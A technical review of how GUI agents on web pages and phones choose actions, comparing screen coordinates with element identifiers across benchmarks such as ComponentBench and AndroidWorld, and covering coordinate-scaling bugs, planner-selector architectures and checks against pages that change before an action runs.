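Aghzal, Stein and Yao compared element identifiers with targets the model generated as text. Many web agents generate screen coordinates instead, and their clicks can miss the intended target.

### From two numbers to a click

The program has to convert the model's coordinates into a point in the browser window. Models measure positions in different ways, so the conversion has to match the model. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, worked with three conventions for a browser window of 1280 by 720 pixels. To click a button at pixel (960, 540), each model should write the following:

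| Model | Scale | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 to 1,000 in each direction | (750, 750) |
| GPT-5.4 | Pixels of the original screenshot | (960, 540) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Pixels of a screenshot resized to 1024 by 768 | (768, 576) |

Claude's resized screenshot has a different shape from the browser window, so the program multiplies x by 1.25 and y by about 0.94.

Only Claude ran through its developer's own computer-use tool in these tests. Guan and colleagues describe Anthropic's and OpenAI's computer-use tools as typically combining screenshots with mouse and keyboard actions. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) lists Anthropic's and Google's tools among the agents that click by pixel coordinates. All three companies' tools therefore appear to use coordinates normally, although neither source rules out that some also accept element references.

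A click can miss because the model wrote the wrong position or because the program converted a correct position incorrectly. The two faults look alike from outside because in both cases the model describes a sensible step and the page does not respond as expected. Shao and colleagues found errors in matching an intended target to the live interface in 15 of the 40 open-source agents they studied, including 5 of the 16 web agents.

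### When the model misses

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, studied the first fault. They scattered unusual icons over a Windows wallpaper and asked small models to locate one of them. Because the researchers knew the rectangle of every icon, they could measure how far each answer (x, y) was from the target. If the rectangle runs from x₁ to x₂ and from y₁ to y₂, the distance is

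d = √(dx² + dy²), with dx = max(x₁ − x, 0, x − x₂) and dy = max(y₁ − y, 0, y − y₂)

An answer inside the rectangle is correct. An answer just outside it is a "biased hallucination", one near another icon is a "misleading hallucination", and one near no icon is a "confusion hallucination". Answers just outside the rectangle made up a substantial share of the errors, and answers near no icon were rare.

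The same pattern appeared on ScreenSpot, a collection of real phone, desktop and web screens. ShowUI-2B, a two-billion-parameter model trained for interfaces, hit the target 75.9% of the time. It came within a relative distance of 0.05 in 84.5% of cases, so just over a third of its misses were close. In a browser window 1280 pixels wide, 0.05 of the width is 64 pixels, enough to hit a neighbouring link. About a quarter of the misses were more than 0.30 away, probably because the model had not found the target.

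Tao and colleagues then looked for warning signs in the model's preferences. In a coordinate such as 0.71, the 7 largely determines the position, and the model scores all ten digits before it writes one. Call these scores v₀ to v₉ and the highest one m. When the highest score belongs to a digit from 1 to 8, the researchers' Peak Sharpness Score simplifies to

m × (m − (v₀ + v₉) / 2)

The score was designed to be higher when neighbouring digits, such as 6 and 8, also rank highly. But the terms for those digits cancel out, so it mostly measures the model's confidence in its first choice. ShowUI-2B's scores averaged 0.59 on correct answers, 0.54 on near misses and 0.40 on other errors. The difference between correct answers and near misses was not statistically significant, so a program using this score would have difficulty detecting a click that is slightly off.

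Cropping the screenshot around the model's first answer, keeping 80% of its width and height, and then asking the model again improves accuracy slightly. Averaged equally over six kinds of target, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 77.5% for ShowUI-2B and from 77.7% to 78.0% for UGround-V1-2B, a similar model. The paper reports larger gains, but its averages for the cropped runs do not match a simple mean of its own results. Both models became worse at finding icons on phone screens.

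These models are very small, so their error rates are a poor guide to current agents. The study is more useful for showing that a model can recognise the right icon and still give a position outside it.

### When the program moves the click

Han's web agent, which came second in a 2026 competition on live websites, had the opposite fault. It used Claude Opus 4.6 throughout. The model received screenshots and output coordinates for a browser window of 1920 by 1080 pixels. In the first full run, none of the agent's 1,312 clicks landed in the right quarter of the window (x > 1440) or the bottom quarter (y > 810).

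To find the cause, Han sent the model a test image with six markers at known positions. The model's answers fitted an image of about 1440 by 810 pixels, because the service that ran the model was shrinking each screenshot before the model saw it. The model gave accurate positions on the smaller image, and the program treated them as positions on the full page. The correct conversion is

click position = model's position × (window size ÷ size of the image the model saw)

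The program had left out a factor of 4/3 when converting coordinates. On the film site IMDb, for example, the model gave (287, 400) as the position of the option "Movie", and the program clicked at (285, 396). With the right conversion, the program turned an almost identical answer into a click at (379, 528), which selected the option.

Each click was off by a quarter of the target's distance from the top-left corner. Clicks on a large button near that corner could still hit it, so the fault is easy to mistake for poor judgement by the model. An agent that returned element numbers would have avoided this error because its program gets the elements' positions from the browser.

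Han fixed the problem by shrinking the screenshots before sending them and measuring the ratio on each run. On one real page, the agent's clicks landed within 1 to 5 pixels of three targets it had previously missed by 122 to 189 pixels. On a 24-task test, the number of tasks solved rose from 8 to 20, and the share that hit the step limit fell from 67% to 4%. The new version included other changes, but Han attributes most of the gain to this fix because misplaced clicks had kept the agent looping until it ran out of steps.

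Some controls do not respond even to an accurate click. The browser draws the options of a standard drop-down menu outside the page, so they never appear in the screenshot. In one task, the model clicked the same menu nine times and then stopped. Some embedded charts also ignore ordinary clicks. Han solved both problems by having the program use the page's structure. For a drop-down menu, the model gives screen coordinates and the name of an option, and the program finds the menu element at that point and sets the option directly.

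In ten tasks where the agent was looping, Han added notes such as "no detectable change" to tell the model that a click had failed. The model acknowledged the notes in its reasoning but kept repeating the action, and it solved none of the ten tasks. An agent that receives an error message for an unlisted element number may therefore not use that message well either.

### The same tasks in four settings

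*ComponentBench* offers the broadest comparison of element numbers and coordinates on web pages. It has 2,910 short tasks, 30 for each of 97 types of component, such as date pickers, sliders and sortable lists. A language model wrote the task descriptions and a coding agent built the pages. A person then completed every task twice, typically in two steps, to confirm that it worked.

In one task, the page shows three similar tables for orders, invoices and payouts. The agent has to filter the invoices to late payments in euros and press that table's "Apply" button. A program checks the final state of the page, so an agent that picks the right filters but doesn't press "Apply" fails.

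Guan and colleagues ran the tasks in four settings:

- **Tree:** the model receives a screenshot and the text of the accessibility tree, and answers with element IDs.
- **Marks:** the model receives a set-of-marks and answers with element IDs.
- **Coordinates:** the model receives only the plain screenshot and answers with positions.
- **Browser-use:** the model works through an open-source framework of that name, which supplies a screenshot, text from the page's code, numbered elements and extra tools.

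The first three settings use the same software, and every run had a limit of 20 steps. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Tree | Marks | Coordinates | Browser-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 73.5 | 63.3 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 | 85.8 |
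| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 | 78.8 |

A seventh model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, ran only with coordinates, using its own software. It solved 12.6% of the tasks, although its developers had trained it specifically for interfaces.

GPT-5 mini solved 34.2 percentage points fewer tasks with coordinates than with the tree. GPT-5.4 was the only one of the six models that did better with coordinates, solving 2.3 points more. Each figure in the table has a margin of error of up to 1.9 points, so the lead of coordinates over the tree for GPT-5.4 is much less certain than their 6.8-point lead over marks.

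With the tree, GPT-5.4 solved 56.5% of all tasks in no more steps than a person had needed, compared with 48.1% with coordinates. The extra tasks it solved with coordinates therefore often took several attempts.

### Why the order changes

The models' scores vary far more with coordinates, from 48.9% to 85.4%, than with the tree, from 77.0% to 89.6%. Element numbers greatly help models that are poor at locating controls by coordinates, but they help more accurate models less. Guan and colleagues suggest that marks can even hinder accurate models by cluttering the screenshot and adding the step of matching a number to a control.

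Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score in every setting and still did better with the tree than with coordinates, so general ability alone does not determine which method works better for a model. Of two small OpenAI models, the newer GPT-5.4 mini scored 28.2 points higher than GPT-5 mini with coordinates but 4.0 points lower with the tree. This comparison supports the view of Sager and colleagues that numbered marks are a temporary aid until models can predict coordinates well.

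Crowded pages favour the tree. Averaged over the models, medium clutter lowered the success rate by 14.3 points with coordinates and by 0.2 points with the tree. Tighter spacing between controls cost 13.6 and 4.5 points. GPT-5.4's preference reversed:

| Clutter on the page | GPT-5.4 with the tree | GPT-5.4 with coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 86.1% |
| Medium | 82.3% | 72.6% |

If a set of tasks contains only these two kinds of page, and c is the share with medium clutter, GPT-5.4's advantage with coordinates is

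4.5(1 − c) − 9.7c

percentage points. The advantage disappears once about 32% of the tasks have medium clutter. In *ComponentBench*, that share is only 16%, so GPT-5.4's overall preference for coordinates partly reflects how clean most of the pages are. The calculation is rough, because the benchmark's designers used clutter as one way to make tasks harder, so cluttered tasks may differ from the others in further respects.

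The tree's lead over coordinates also grew with task difficulty, from 4.6 points on the easiest tasks to 21.9 on the hardest, averaged over the six models. Guan and colleagues built a separate set of 912 harder tasks but published no results for the tree or marks on it. Gemini 3 Flash solved 60.9% of these tasks with coordinates and 84.5% with browser-use, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.4% with coordinates.

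The type of component also matters. This table shows average percentages across the six models for some of the benchmark's 14 families.

| Family | Tree | Marks | Coordinates | Browser-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag-and-drop and resizing columns | 72.1 | 31.8 | 57.4 | 29.7 |
| Sliders and other precise input | 53.8 | 53.9 | 56.2 | 74.0 |
| Text and code editors | 67.8 | 49.7 | 46.4 | 83.6 |
| Dates and times | 76.2 | 65.8 | 59.4 | 83.4 |
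| Buttons, links and navigation | 96.1 | 89.9 | 83.1 | 97.3 |

Browser-use had the best average in most families but the worst for drag-and-drop, because its actions on page elements cannot reproduce a real drag. The gap between the tree and marks settings is harder to explain, since the model named its targets by ID in both. Guan and colleagues studied a related component, the bar that resizes two panes, and found that success depended on whether the agent's view of the page included the bar as a control. A missing mark could similarly prevent the agent from dragging a handle.

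The average success rate on standard drop-down menus was only 53.1% across all models and settings, although people needed 1.4 steps on average. Han found that the menu options never appear in a screenshot, which may explain part of the low success rate.

### Errors after finding the element

Most failures in *ComponentBench* happened after the agent had found the right control. Guan and colleagues sorted 8,864 failed runs by main cause, covering five models in the tree, marks and coordinate settings. In 20.2%, the agent could not set a slider or meter to the required value. In 19.9%, a menu closed, an editing mode ended or a selection was lost before the agent had finished. The agent did not confirm its changes in 11.6%, and it missed the target or picked the wrong one in only 11.2%.

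The last share is uncertain. A language model separately labelled the failed runs of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and attributed 31.6% of them to choosing the wrong target. The two sets of labels cover different models and use different categories, so they are not directly comparable. Either way, most of these failures were valid but wrong actions or incomplete sequences, which an accurate candidate list would not prevent.

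In one failed run with coordinates, GPT-5 mini had to drag the role "Editor" from one list to another. It aimed one row too high and moved "Admin" instead, then moved "Editor" as well but never put "Admin" back. With element numbers, it could have selected the "Editor" row by its number without judging its vertical position on the screen.

In the other run, GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a meter to 42%. It chose the correct meter from the start, but the bar was only about 100 pixels long, so each pixel changed the value by about one percentage point. The agent made smaller and smaller corrections and ran out of steps at 28%. An ID would identify the whole bar, so the agent would still need to choose a point on it or have another way to enter the value. This fits the figures for sliders and other precise input, where the tree had no advantage over coordinates.

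### Separating what the model sees from how it answers

*ComponentBench* does not show how much of the tree's advantage comes from element IDs. In the tree setting, the model receives the same screenshot as in the coordinate setting plus a text description of the page. It may do better because the description identifies the active filter or explains an icon, rather than because it can answer with an element ID. Marks add less information than the description, but they also alter the screenshot.

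A better-controlled test would keep the model's input the same and change only the form of its answer. *D-GARA* ran a test close to this, in which Gemini 2.5 did much worse when it had to work out positions itself.

*ProSoftArena* (2026) covers professional Windows programs such as Photoshop and AutoCAD, not web pages. GPT-5 completed 28.9% of the basic tasks when it had only a screenshot and clicked by coordinates. Adding the accessibility tree raised this to 45.1%, even though the model still clicked by coordinates, because the tree contains positions that it can copy. Copying a position is close to selecting an element, so this comparison does not isolate the value of element numbers. It does show that an agent can gain a lot from the tree without returning an element number.

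With marks, GPT-5 completed 36.4% of the basic tasks, but on longer tasks it did better with marks (19.1%) than with the tree (13.5%). *ProSoftArena* attributes such differences partly to the software. Marks can cover small, closely spaced controls, but they help on toolbars full of icons, where the tree may record only that a button exists.

In the browser-use setting, an agent could take up to four actions per step, or 80 within the 20-step limit, compared with 20 in the other settings. It also had other tools and ran on different software. Because of these differences, its higher scores do not show that numbered elements work better than coordinates.

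The benchmark may understate how well models perform with coordinates. Guan and colleagues ran OpenAI's models through a general chat interface instead of the company's computer-use tool, and the screenshots showed no mouse pointer. They warn that the models might do better in their native tools. The benchmark may also overstate how well models perform with the tree, because almost all of its pages use three established component libraries and probably describe their controls better than the sites with unlabelled buttons in Vardanyan's account.

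### Agents that can use both

An agent can use both element numbers and screen coordinates. In *ProSoftArena*, one operation moves the mouse to a numbered element and another moves it to a position on the screen. The prompt tells the model to use element numbers very often and positions rarely, because positions are "highly inaccurate". If the intended element has no number, the model should use coordinates. This would let it click a control that is missing from the list, or an empty area of a document where it needs to type.

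The agents often failed to use this option, which only helps if the model detects that its target is missing from the list. When a visible control had no mark, they tended to answer with an element number anyway, and so could not click it. This resembles the arbitrary choices that Aghzal, Stein and Yao saw when models had to select from a list.

The web agent in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* makes finer distinctions about which actions use element references and which use screen positions. It can click or drag using either. Hovering, ticking checkboxes and choosing from drop-down menus require a reference, while double-clicking requires a position. To fill a field that has no reference, the agent has to click a point and then type into whatever is active. Han found this sequence unreliable because a slightly misplaced click sends the text to the wrong field or to none. The tool's definition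 specifies that positions are measured from the top-left corner of the visible page, not of a resized image, which guards against the conversion error in Han's agent.

A faster version, NorthCUA-Ultrafast, attaches a small network to the model to score the available operations and up to 150 listed elements. If the best operation and the best element both have a probability of at least 0.8, the program executes that choice immediately. Otherwise, the model writes its action in the usual way and can use coordinates. The model always handles text entry because the network cannot write text.

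On 812 web tasks, the ordinary agent succeeded in 521, or 64.2%. The better of two Ultrafast variants succeeded in 492, or 60.6%, and took 31.1% of its actions directly from the selection network. On 320 tasks that all three agents solved, this variant was 2.3 times as fast as the ordinary agent. The runs also used different settings for generating text, so selection may not explain all of the difference in success or speed.

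## Phones: choosing from candidates, and what the candidates leave out

Most of what agents do on a phone could come from a candidate list. Zhang counted 14,823 operations that seven agents carried out on AndroidWorld and compared each with the accessibility tree recorded just before it. A program could have built 82.6% of these operations from the tree and the phone's system actions. Another 11.1% entered or edited text, and 6.3% were taps or drags not tied to any widget, such as a tap on a map or a stroke on a drawing canvas.

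The share for text is close to the 12.4% of actions for which Dai and colleagues needed a language model to supply content. Their figure also includes opening apps and answering questions, however. Zhang's text category includes names copied from the user's instruction, values the agent had to find or compose, and taps on single keys of the on-screen keyboard.

Failed runs inflate the share of widget-free operations. Seven agents each attempted 116 tasks once, and 671 of the 812 runs succeeded. The 141 failed runs averaged about 46 operations each, compared with 12 in successful runs, and account for 763 of the 931 widget-free operations. In successful runs, only 2.0% of operations were widget-free. Agents may tap at random when they are lost, or the tasks that need widget-free taps may be harder, and the count doesn't separate these explanations. It also includes at least one agent that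 picks elements from a list and so rarely taps anywhere else.

These actions are concentrated in a few tasks, since only five of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks involve drawing or maps. If the 2.0% were instead spread evenly over runs of 12 operations, about a fifth of the runs would need such an action. Text entry is spread over many more tasks, so leaving it off the list should hurt performance more.

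When the right action isn't among the candidates, a better model for choosing between them doesn't help. *Learning to Formalize* (2026), which studies this problem in robot control, calls it the candidate-interface gap and trains a small generative model to propose the missing options.

### Gaps in the tree on a real phone

Zhang's 82.6% is the share of operations that a program could construct, whether or not they would work. *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that people install on the phone as an ordinary app. The agent got no useful tree from custom canvases, games and some web pages embedded in apps, so for these a vision model reads the screenshot and lists the elements and their positions.

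An agent's own interface can also hide elements from it. Coati shows its progress in a small window over the app, and Android marks every element under a touchable window as invisible. On one ordinary screen, Coati could read only 2 of 63 elements. After the developers let touches pass through the window, it could read 62. Filtering out invisible elements is normally sensible, but before this change it would have left the model with almost nothing to choose from.

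Some taps offered as candidates also failed, even though the accessibility tree marked the elements as visible, enabled and clickable. Certain scrolling lists ignored taps from the accessibility service, so Coati now triggers the element's own click action if a tap on a list item leaves the screen unchanged. Just after launch, one app dropped presses of 50 milliseconds or longer, so the developers shortened all taps to 20 milliseconds.

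### A planner and a selector

*ScopeAct* fills the gaps in the candidate list by dividing the work between two models. The large model, GPT-6.1 Sol, plans, recovers from problems and reviews the result. The small model, GPT-6 Luna, runs through an interface that only lets it return one of the choices supplied.

Sol first turns the instruction into a series of subgoals. Each has a stopping condition visible on the screen, such as "stop when the saved expense is displayed", and the exact text that the subgoal requires. Luna then picks one candidate after another until it returns DONE or BREAK. The program checks a DONE before accepting it, for example by confirming that the required values are in their fields. If another subgoal remains, Luna starts on it without a call to Sol. After the last subgoal, Sol compares the screen with the user's original instruction and either ends the task or adds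 more subgoals.

Luna receives the current screen and the actions it has taken since it last started work on the current subgoal. It has no record of earlier screens. So when a value is in another app, Sol reads it during a review and plans the remaining steps from there.

So the review is more than a final check. Sol handled 1,827 ordinary calls over 348 runs. Subtracting one plan per run and 414 rescues leaves about 1,065 reviews, or three per task, and in 215 runs at least one review led to further subgoals. Luna, the small model, handled 18.0 requests per task, which produced 14.3 actions on the phone. Luna makes most of the choices, but Sol looks at the screen about every three actions.

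### Two budgets and a corrected evaluator

Zhang ran each of the 116 task templates with three random seeds, which change details such as names and amounts. *ScopeAct* succeeded in 96.3% of the 348 runs with an extended budget and in 81.0% at AndroidWorld's official action limit.

The extended budget allows 30 minutes and 100 actions. The official limit depends on a complexity value c that the benchmark assigns to each task:

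limit = ⌊10c⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and the median limit is 12. An action counts once even if the program needs several operations to carry it out, so entering a prepared text value counts as one action.

The two budgets also use different evaluators. Zhang found that AndroidWorld's own checks reject correct results in five task templates. One requires a screen brightness of exactly 255, although the phone's settings display 100% for anything from 249 up. Another expects a file name without an extension, although the notes app Markor adds ".md" by default. Under the extended budget, a run succeeds if it passes either the original check or Zhang's correction. The official figure uses only the original checks.

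Both percentages come from the same runs, so we can break down the difference between them. With the extended budget, 335 runs succeeded. Six of these passed only because of the corrections, and 47 went over the official limit, which leaves 282. The action limit therefore explains nearly all of the difference. However, Zhang applied that limit after the runs, and *ScopeAct* might have planned differently if it had been given the limit beforehand.

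Budgets have a large effect on other agents' scores too, so a score on AndroidWorld means little unless the budget is given. Minitap, the agent in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026), has a published score of 100%. In Zhang's runs, with Sol as its model, it scored 92.8% under the extended budget and 77.6% at the official limit. Ying and colleagues tested three open-source agents with reported scores of about 90% and measured between 59% and 78%. Most failures were runs that reached the step limit, because the agents' released settings allow up to about 120 steps.

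### Removing one part at a time

Zhang repeated the experiment with parts of *ScopeAct* removed or replaced. The table gives the share of successful runs.

| Change | Extended budget | Official limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.0% |
| Sol selects instead of Luna | 96.8% | 84.8% |
| No automatic interruptions | 95.1% | 77.3% |
| No coordinate candidates | 93.4% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B selects instead of Luna | 89.9% | 57.8% |
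| Sol selects in a single loop, with no plan, rescue or review | 79.9% | 72.4% |
| No text binding | 77.6% | 49.7% |
| No review | 74.4% | 64.7% |
| No rescue | 60.3% | 58.0% |
| Crude list of every visible node | 58.0% | 46.6% |
| Luna alone, with no planner | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Success fell by 38 points with the crude list, even though the model was still choosing from candidates. Part of that loss is unrelated to filtering, because this version also lacked text binding and coordinate candidates. Removing text binding alone lowered success to 77.6%, so the remaining 20 points or so probably reflect the unusable entries, the poor descriptions and the cut-off at 253 candidates, with a small contribution from the missing coordinates. This division is rough, because the effects of two removals need not add up.

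Without text binding, Luna had to type on the on-screen keyboard. The average run grew from 14.3 to 34.7 actions and from 98 to 187 seconds, which explains why the official score dropped so far. Coordinate candidates made much less difference. Only 13 runs succeeded with them and failed without them, and 10 of those were drawing or map tasks, as expected from the clustering in the coverage count.

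Success fell by 16 points, to 79.9%, when Sol, the large model, chose every action from the same list without the plan, the rescues or the review. The task also ended as soon as Sol returned DONE. These changes to the structure around the selector account for the loss, since success was 96.8% when Sol replaced Luna inside the full system. Under the extended budget, using Sol as the selector added half a point and cost 22 times as much.

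Excluding tasks that ask a question, the program accepted every subgoal as complete in 254 of the runs without a review, but the task itself was complete in only 196. In the other 58, the agent stopped too soon. Stopping was an action the system could execute, so no check of the interface elements would have prevented the mistake. The full system solved 251 of the same 254 tasks.

Luna on its own solved 16.7% of the tasks. This score reflects more than its ability to select, because it also had no prepared text and no way to write an answer for the 25 task templates that ask for one. But those limitations can't explain the whole drop, since the system still solved more than three-quarters of the tasks when it had a planner but no prepared text.

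A model can waste most of its budget even when every choice it makes is well formed. Zhang used Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, without extra training, and constrained decoding limited each of its replies to a single identifier. It still took 18.6 actions on tasks that Luna finished in 12.7. It also asked for help far less often, returning BREAK 0.02 times per task compared with 0.85 for Luna. With enough time the system recovered from most of these problems, but at the official limit it scored 23 points lower than Luna.

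All these figures come from one system and one benchmark. Sol's instructions also list pitfalls in particular apps, so success could be lower in apps without such advice.

### What a selector gets wrong on its own

Luna is a decision model, meaning that it chooses from the options it is given instead of writing text. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, is another. Researchers have tested Jev in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where it is easier to see why a choice was wrong.

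*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) examined 183 errors that Jev made when deciding alone. In 41% of them, Jev answered every question about the facts correctly but got the next subgoal wrong. In another 37%, it got the facts and the subgoal right when asked about them separately, but then chose an action that did not pursue the subgoal. When the request also included the facts a planner would need, Jev's choices improved by only 5.3 points.

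Completion rates are lowest on tasks with several dependent steps. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), Jev completed 75.0% of the tasks that only required moving an object, but 9.7% of those that required cleaning the object first. Across all task types, six models acting as selectors completed between 38.8% and 64.2%. One of them, a Qwen model, completed 38.8% in a prompted version and 58.2% in a constrained version, so enforcing the choice may help some models considerably.

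Ying and colleagues found similar problems on phones, using Jev as a fast selector inside Coati. One task was to hide every listing marked "Sold" in a car-market app. Five of the six sold listings were below the edge of the screen, so the selector hid only one and reported that it had finished. In another case, it was about to submit an order for two copies when the user wanted three. The developers addressed the first problem by having the large model plan the repetition once. The program then applies the plan to each matching item and records whether it reached the end of the list. For the second problem, a model checks the screenshot against the task before the agent taps buttons such as "Submit" or "Pay".

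With these safeguards and a large model for difficult steps, the selector cut the median time on everyday tasks from 64 to 39 seconds, with comparable success. In a separate test on a real phone, the agent completed all 27 runs, compared with 26 when the large model decided every step. The selector handled 81% of the steps. The agent took more steps on average, 13.2 instead of 10.4, but each was much quicker.

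For AndroidWorld, however, Ying and colleagues had the large model decide every step. They argue that most steps there require reading the task and the screen together, which the selector does less well. Using Gemini 3.8 Flash, Coati succeeded in 86.5% of runs under the official step limit. This is higher than *ScopeAct*'s 81.0%, but the systems used different large models, and *ScopeAct*'s step limit was applied after its runs.

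Faster agents can also be less reliable. *When Faster Decisions Do Not Make Better Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev in several agents, including one on AndroidWorld. Zhang summarises the finding as faster decisions alongside lower task success and failed recovery. According to *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the study's ALFWorld experiments compared three versions: the original agent, a language model choosing from a list, and Jev choosing from the same list. This separates the effect of the list from the effect of the model. The AndroidWorld experiments compared only the original agent and the one with Jev, so a loss of reliability there could come from either the list or the model.

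*General Decision Models* (2026) found the same pattern in simulated customer service for shops and airlines. Jev chose which tool to use and a language model filled in the details. Typical conversations became shorter, but fewer succeeded and the slowest took longer, because the agent needed extra turns to deal with the consequences of each bad choice. After a wrong tap on a phone, the agent must similarly recognise that it is on the wrong screen and then leave it.

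The order of the list may matter as well. Song and colleagues gave Jev 1,700 exam questions, presenting the same answer options in eight different orders. One version of Jev answered 855 questions correctly in the original order, but got 231 of those wrong in at least one of the other orders. It got substantially fewer wrong when the questions were repeated in the same order. This result may not carry over to phone screens, and nobody appears to have run the test on a phone agent's candidates. But a program that lists elements in tree order also puts them in an order unrelated to the task, and an app update could change that order.

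### The same large model with different ways of acting

Zhang also ran ten other agents on the same tasks, and several of them used Sol. These runs come closest to showing how much selection helps an agent whose model is already strong.

M3A, the agent by Rawles and colleagues, falls between a complete candidate list and free-form control. Under its prompt, which *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) reproduces, the model picks an element by number but writes the operation and any text itself. AndroidWorld's action format, as *AndroidFlux* (2026) lists it, also accepts a point on the screen instead of the number. The format itself doesn't stop a model from giving a number that matches no element or trying to type into a button.

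SeeAct-V is a free-form agent. Sol decides what to press, and a separate model, UGround, finds the position in the screenshot.

| Agent | How it chooses an action | Extended budget | Official limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Droid | An 8-billion-parameter model scores candidates, and Sol adds text | 52.0% | 45.7% |
| *ScopeAct*, single loop | Sol picks a complete candidate and adds text | 79.9% | 72.4% |
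| T3A | Sol reads the screen as text and writes the action | 85.3% | 72.1% |
| SeeAct-V | Sol decides, UGround finds the position | 87.9% | 75.0% |
| M3A | Sol picks an element number and writes the rest | 88.8% | 79.3% |
| *ScopeAct*, full system | Sol plans and reviews, Luna picks a complete candidate | 96.3% | 81.0% |

V-Droid scores far below the full *ScopeAct*, even using the 59.5% that V-Droid's own developers measured. It rates candidates for the whole task at once, without planning or review, and uses a small selector. Its low score is therefore fairly good evidence that selection is not enough on its own, though only weak evidence against using selection.

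The single loop and M3A are a better comparison, because Sol made every decision in both. The single loop, which used complete candidates, scored 8.9 points lower than M3A under the extended budget and 6.9 lower at the official limit. But M3A also summarises the effect of each action before the next one, using a second call to the model, and its instructions were written for an agent that works alone, whereas the single loop's were written for Luna. The comparison therefore shows no obvious advantage in giving a strong model a well-built list instead of letting it write its own parameters, but M3A's other advantages mean it doesn't show that complete candidates are harmful.

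M3A and SeeAct-V locate targets differently, but their scores are close, 0.9 points apart under the extended budget and 4.3 at the official limit. M3A's results varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so neither difference is convincing. For the same reason, *ScopeAct*'s 1.7-point lead over M3A at the official limit could easily be chance. On medium-difficulty tasks, M3A was ahead of *ScopeAct*, 75.9% to 66.7%.

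The model matters far more than any of this. In 2024, with GPT-4 Turbo, M3A completed 25.4% of AndroidWorld's tasks with the numbered screenshot and 30.6% with the accessibility tree alone. With Sol, it still picks a number and writes the rest, but it completes 79.3% at the official limit. Dai and colleagues' early test is consistent with this: GPT-4 completed 34.5% of the tasks when it scored complete candidates, not much more than M3A did with a model from the same family.

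Gemini 2.5's loss in *D-GARA* showed that knowing where an element is can greatly help a model that locates targets badly. The full results also include measurements taken with interruptions such as low-battery warnings.

| Model | Positions from | Success, no interruptions | Success, with interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Interface file | 80.26% | 68.42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Screenshot | 45.33% | 41.33% |
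| AgentCPM-GUI | Interface file | 59.87% | 26.97% |
| AgentCPM-GUI | Screenshot | 56.58% | 19.74% |

The effect of supplying positions is the difference between two rows, not between the two columns. In normal use, Gemini lost more than two-fifths of its successes when it had to find the positions itself, while AgentCPM-GUI, which was trained for phone interfaces, lost only 3.3 percentage points. Neither model received a candidate list, so the experiment measures only the benefit of being given positions, which is one part of what a list provides. SeeAct-V gets much the same benefit from a specialised model that locates elements, and *ComponentBench* found that, on web pages, the benefit shrinks as models get better at predicting coordinates.

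On phones, the measured benefit of selection is mostly that tasks are cheaper and faster. Luna's 18 requests per task cost about 1.6 cents. *ScopeAct* as a whole cost about 10 cents per task, compared with 63 cents for M3A, and took an average of 98 seconds instead of 235. A small model can make most of the choices because each one is a complete action that the program can carry out. The gains in success appear when another model sets the subgoals, supplies the text and checks whether the task is done.

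## Changing and hostile interfaces

The screen can change in the seconds between when the program reads it and when the agent acts, so the chosen ID may no longer refer to the intended element. Vardanyan gives the example of a "Cancel" button with the ID 10. If the page redraws and a "Delete" button receives the same ID, an agent that chose 10 to cancel will delete something instead.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the problem by what an action refers to. Let bind(a, s) be the element or value that action a refers to in state s. If the program reads the page in state s₁ and acts in state s₂, the action has lost its intended target when

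bind(a, s₁) ≠ bind(a, s₂)

If the element no longer exists, the program can report an error. It is worse if the action can still be executed but now affects something else.

Jiang and colleagues tested 10 open-source browser agents on nine pages they built and five real websites. On some pages the layout changed while the model was deciding, for example when a pop-up covered a link. On others a price changed or a one-time password expired. Every agent failed on at least one of these three kinds of change.

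When the layout changed, agents that clicked by coordinates failed because the click landed on whatever was now at that point. Agents that referred to page elements often still worked. Midscene, an agent that read the page's structure but clicked by position, also failed. So for layout changes, how the agent specified its target mattered more than what the model had read. This advantage of element IDs over coordinates doesn't depend on how well the model locates things.

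Element IDs did not help when a value changed. In one test, the agent had to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less. The price was $500 when the model decided and $700 when the program clicked. The "Buy" button was the same element throughout, so an ID check would have passed.

### Checks before and after an action

Vardanyan's program adds a version number to each element's ID, so 1:10 means element 10 in snapshot 1. The program takes a new snapshot after each action and rejects actions that use IDs from earlier snapshots. But a page can also change by itself, and if that doesn't trigger a new snapshot, the old version number still matches.

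The program therefore needs to check the live screen just before it acts. It can confirm that the intended app is still in the foreground, that the element still has the same role and label, and that nothing covers it. If the decision depended on a price, the program should also confirm that the price has not changed.

Many agents lack such checks. Shao and colleagues found that 33% of the 40 open-source agents they studied sent actions without confirming that the target was ready. One web agent reused an old search bar between queries. They also found that 20% of the agents, including some of the same ones, reported results before the screen had updated. The phone agent AppAgent crashed when it tried to tap element 70 after detecting only 66.

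Checks can also be too strict. LaVague, a web agent, rejected a control because something covered its centre, although other parts were still clickable.

Jiang and colleagues' defence monitors the page the whole time the model is deciding. The browser records changes to the page's structure, text, relevant attributes and element sizes. Just before acting, the program checks for recorded changes. If it finds any, it cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the unprotected period from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second.

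In the published algorithm, any recorded change cancels the action, so a rotating advertisement could stop the agent repeatedly. Checking only the chosen element would cause fewer interruptions but could miss an important change elsewhere, such as a new delivery date.

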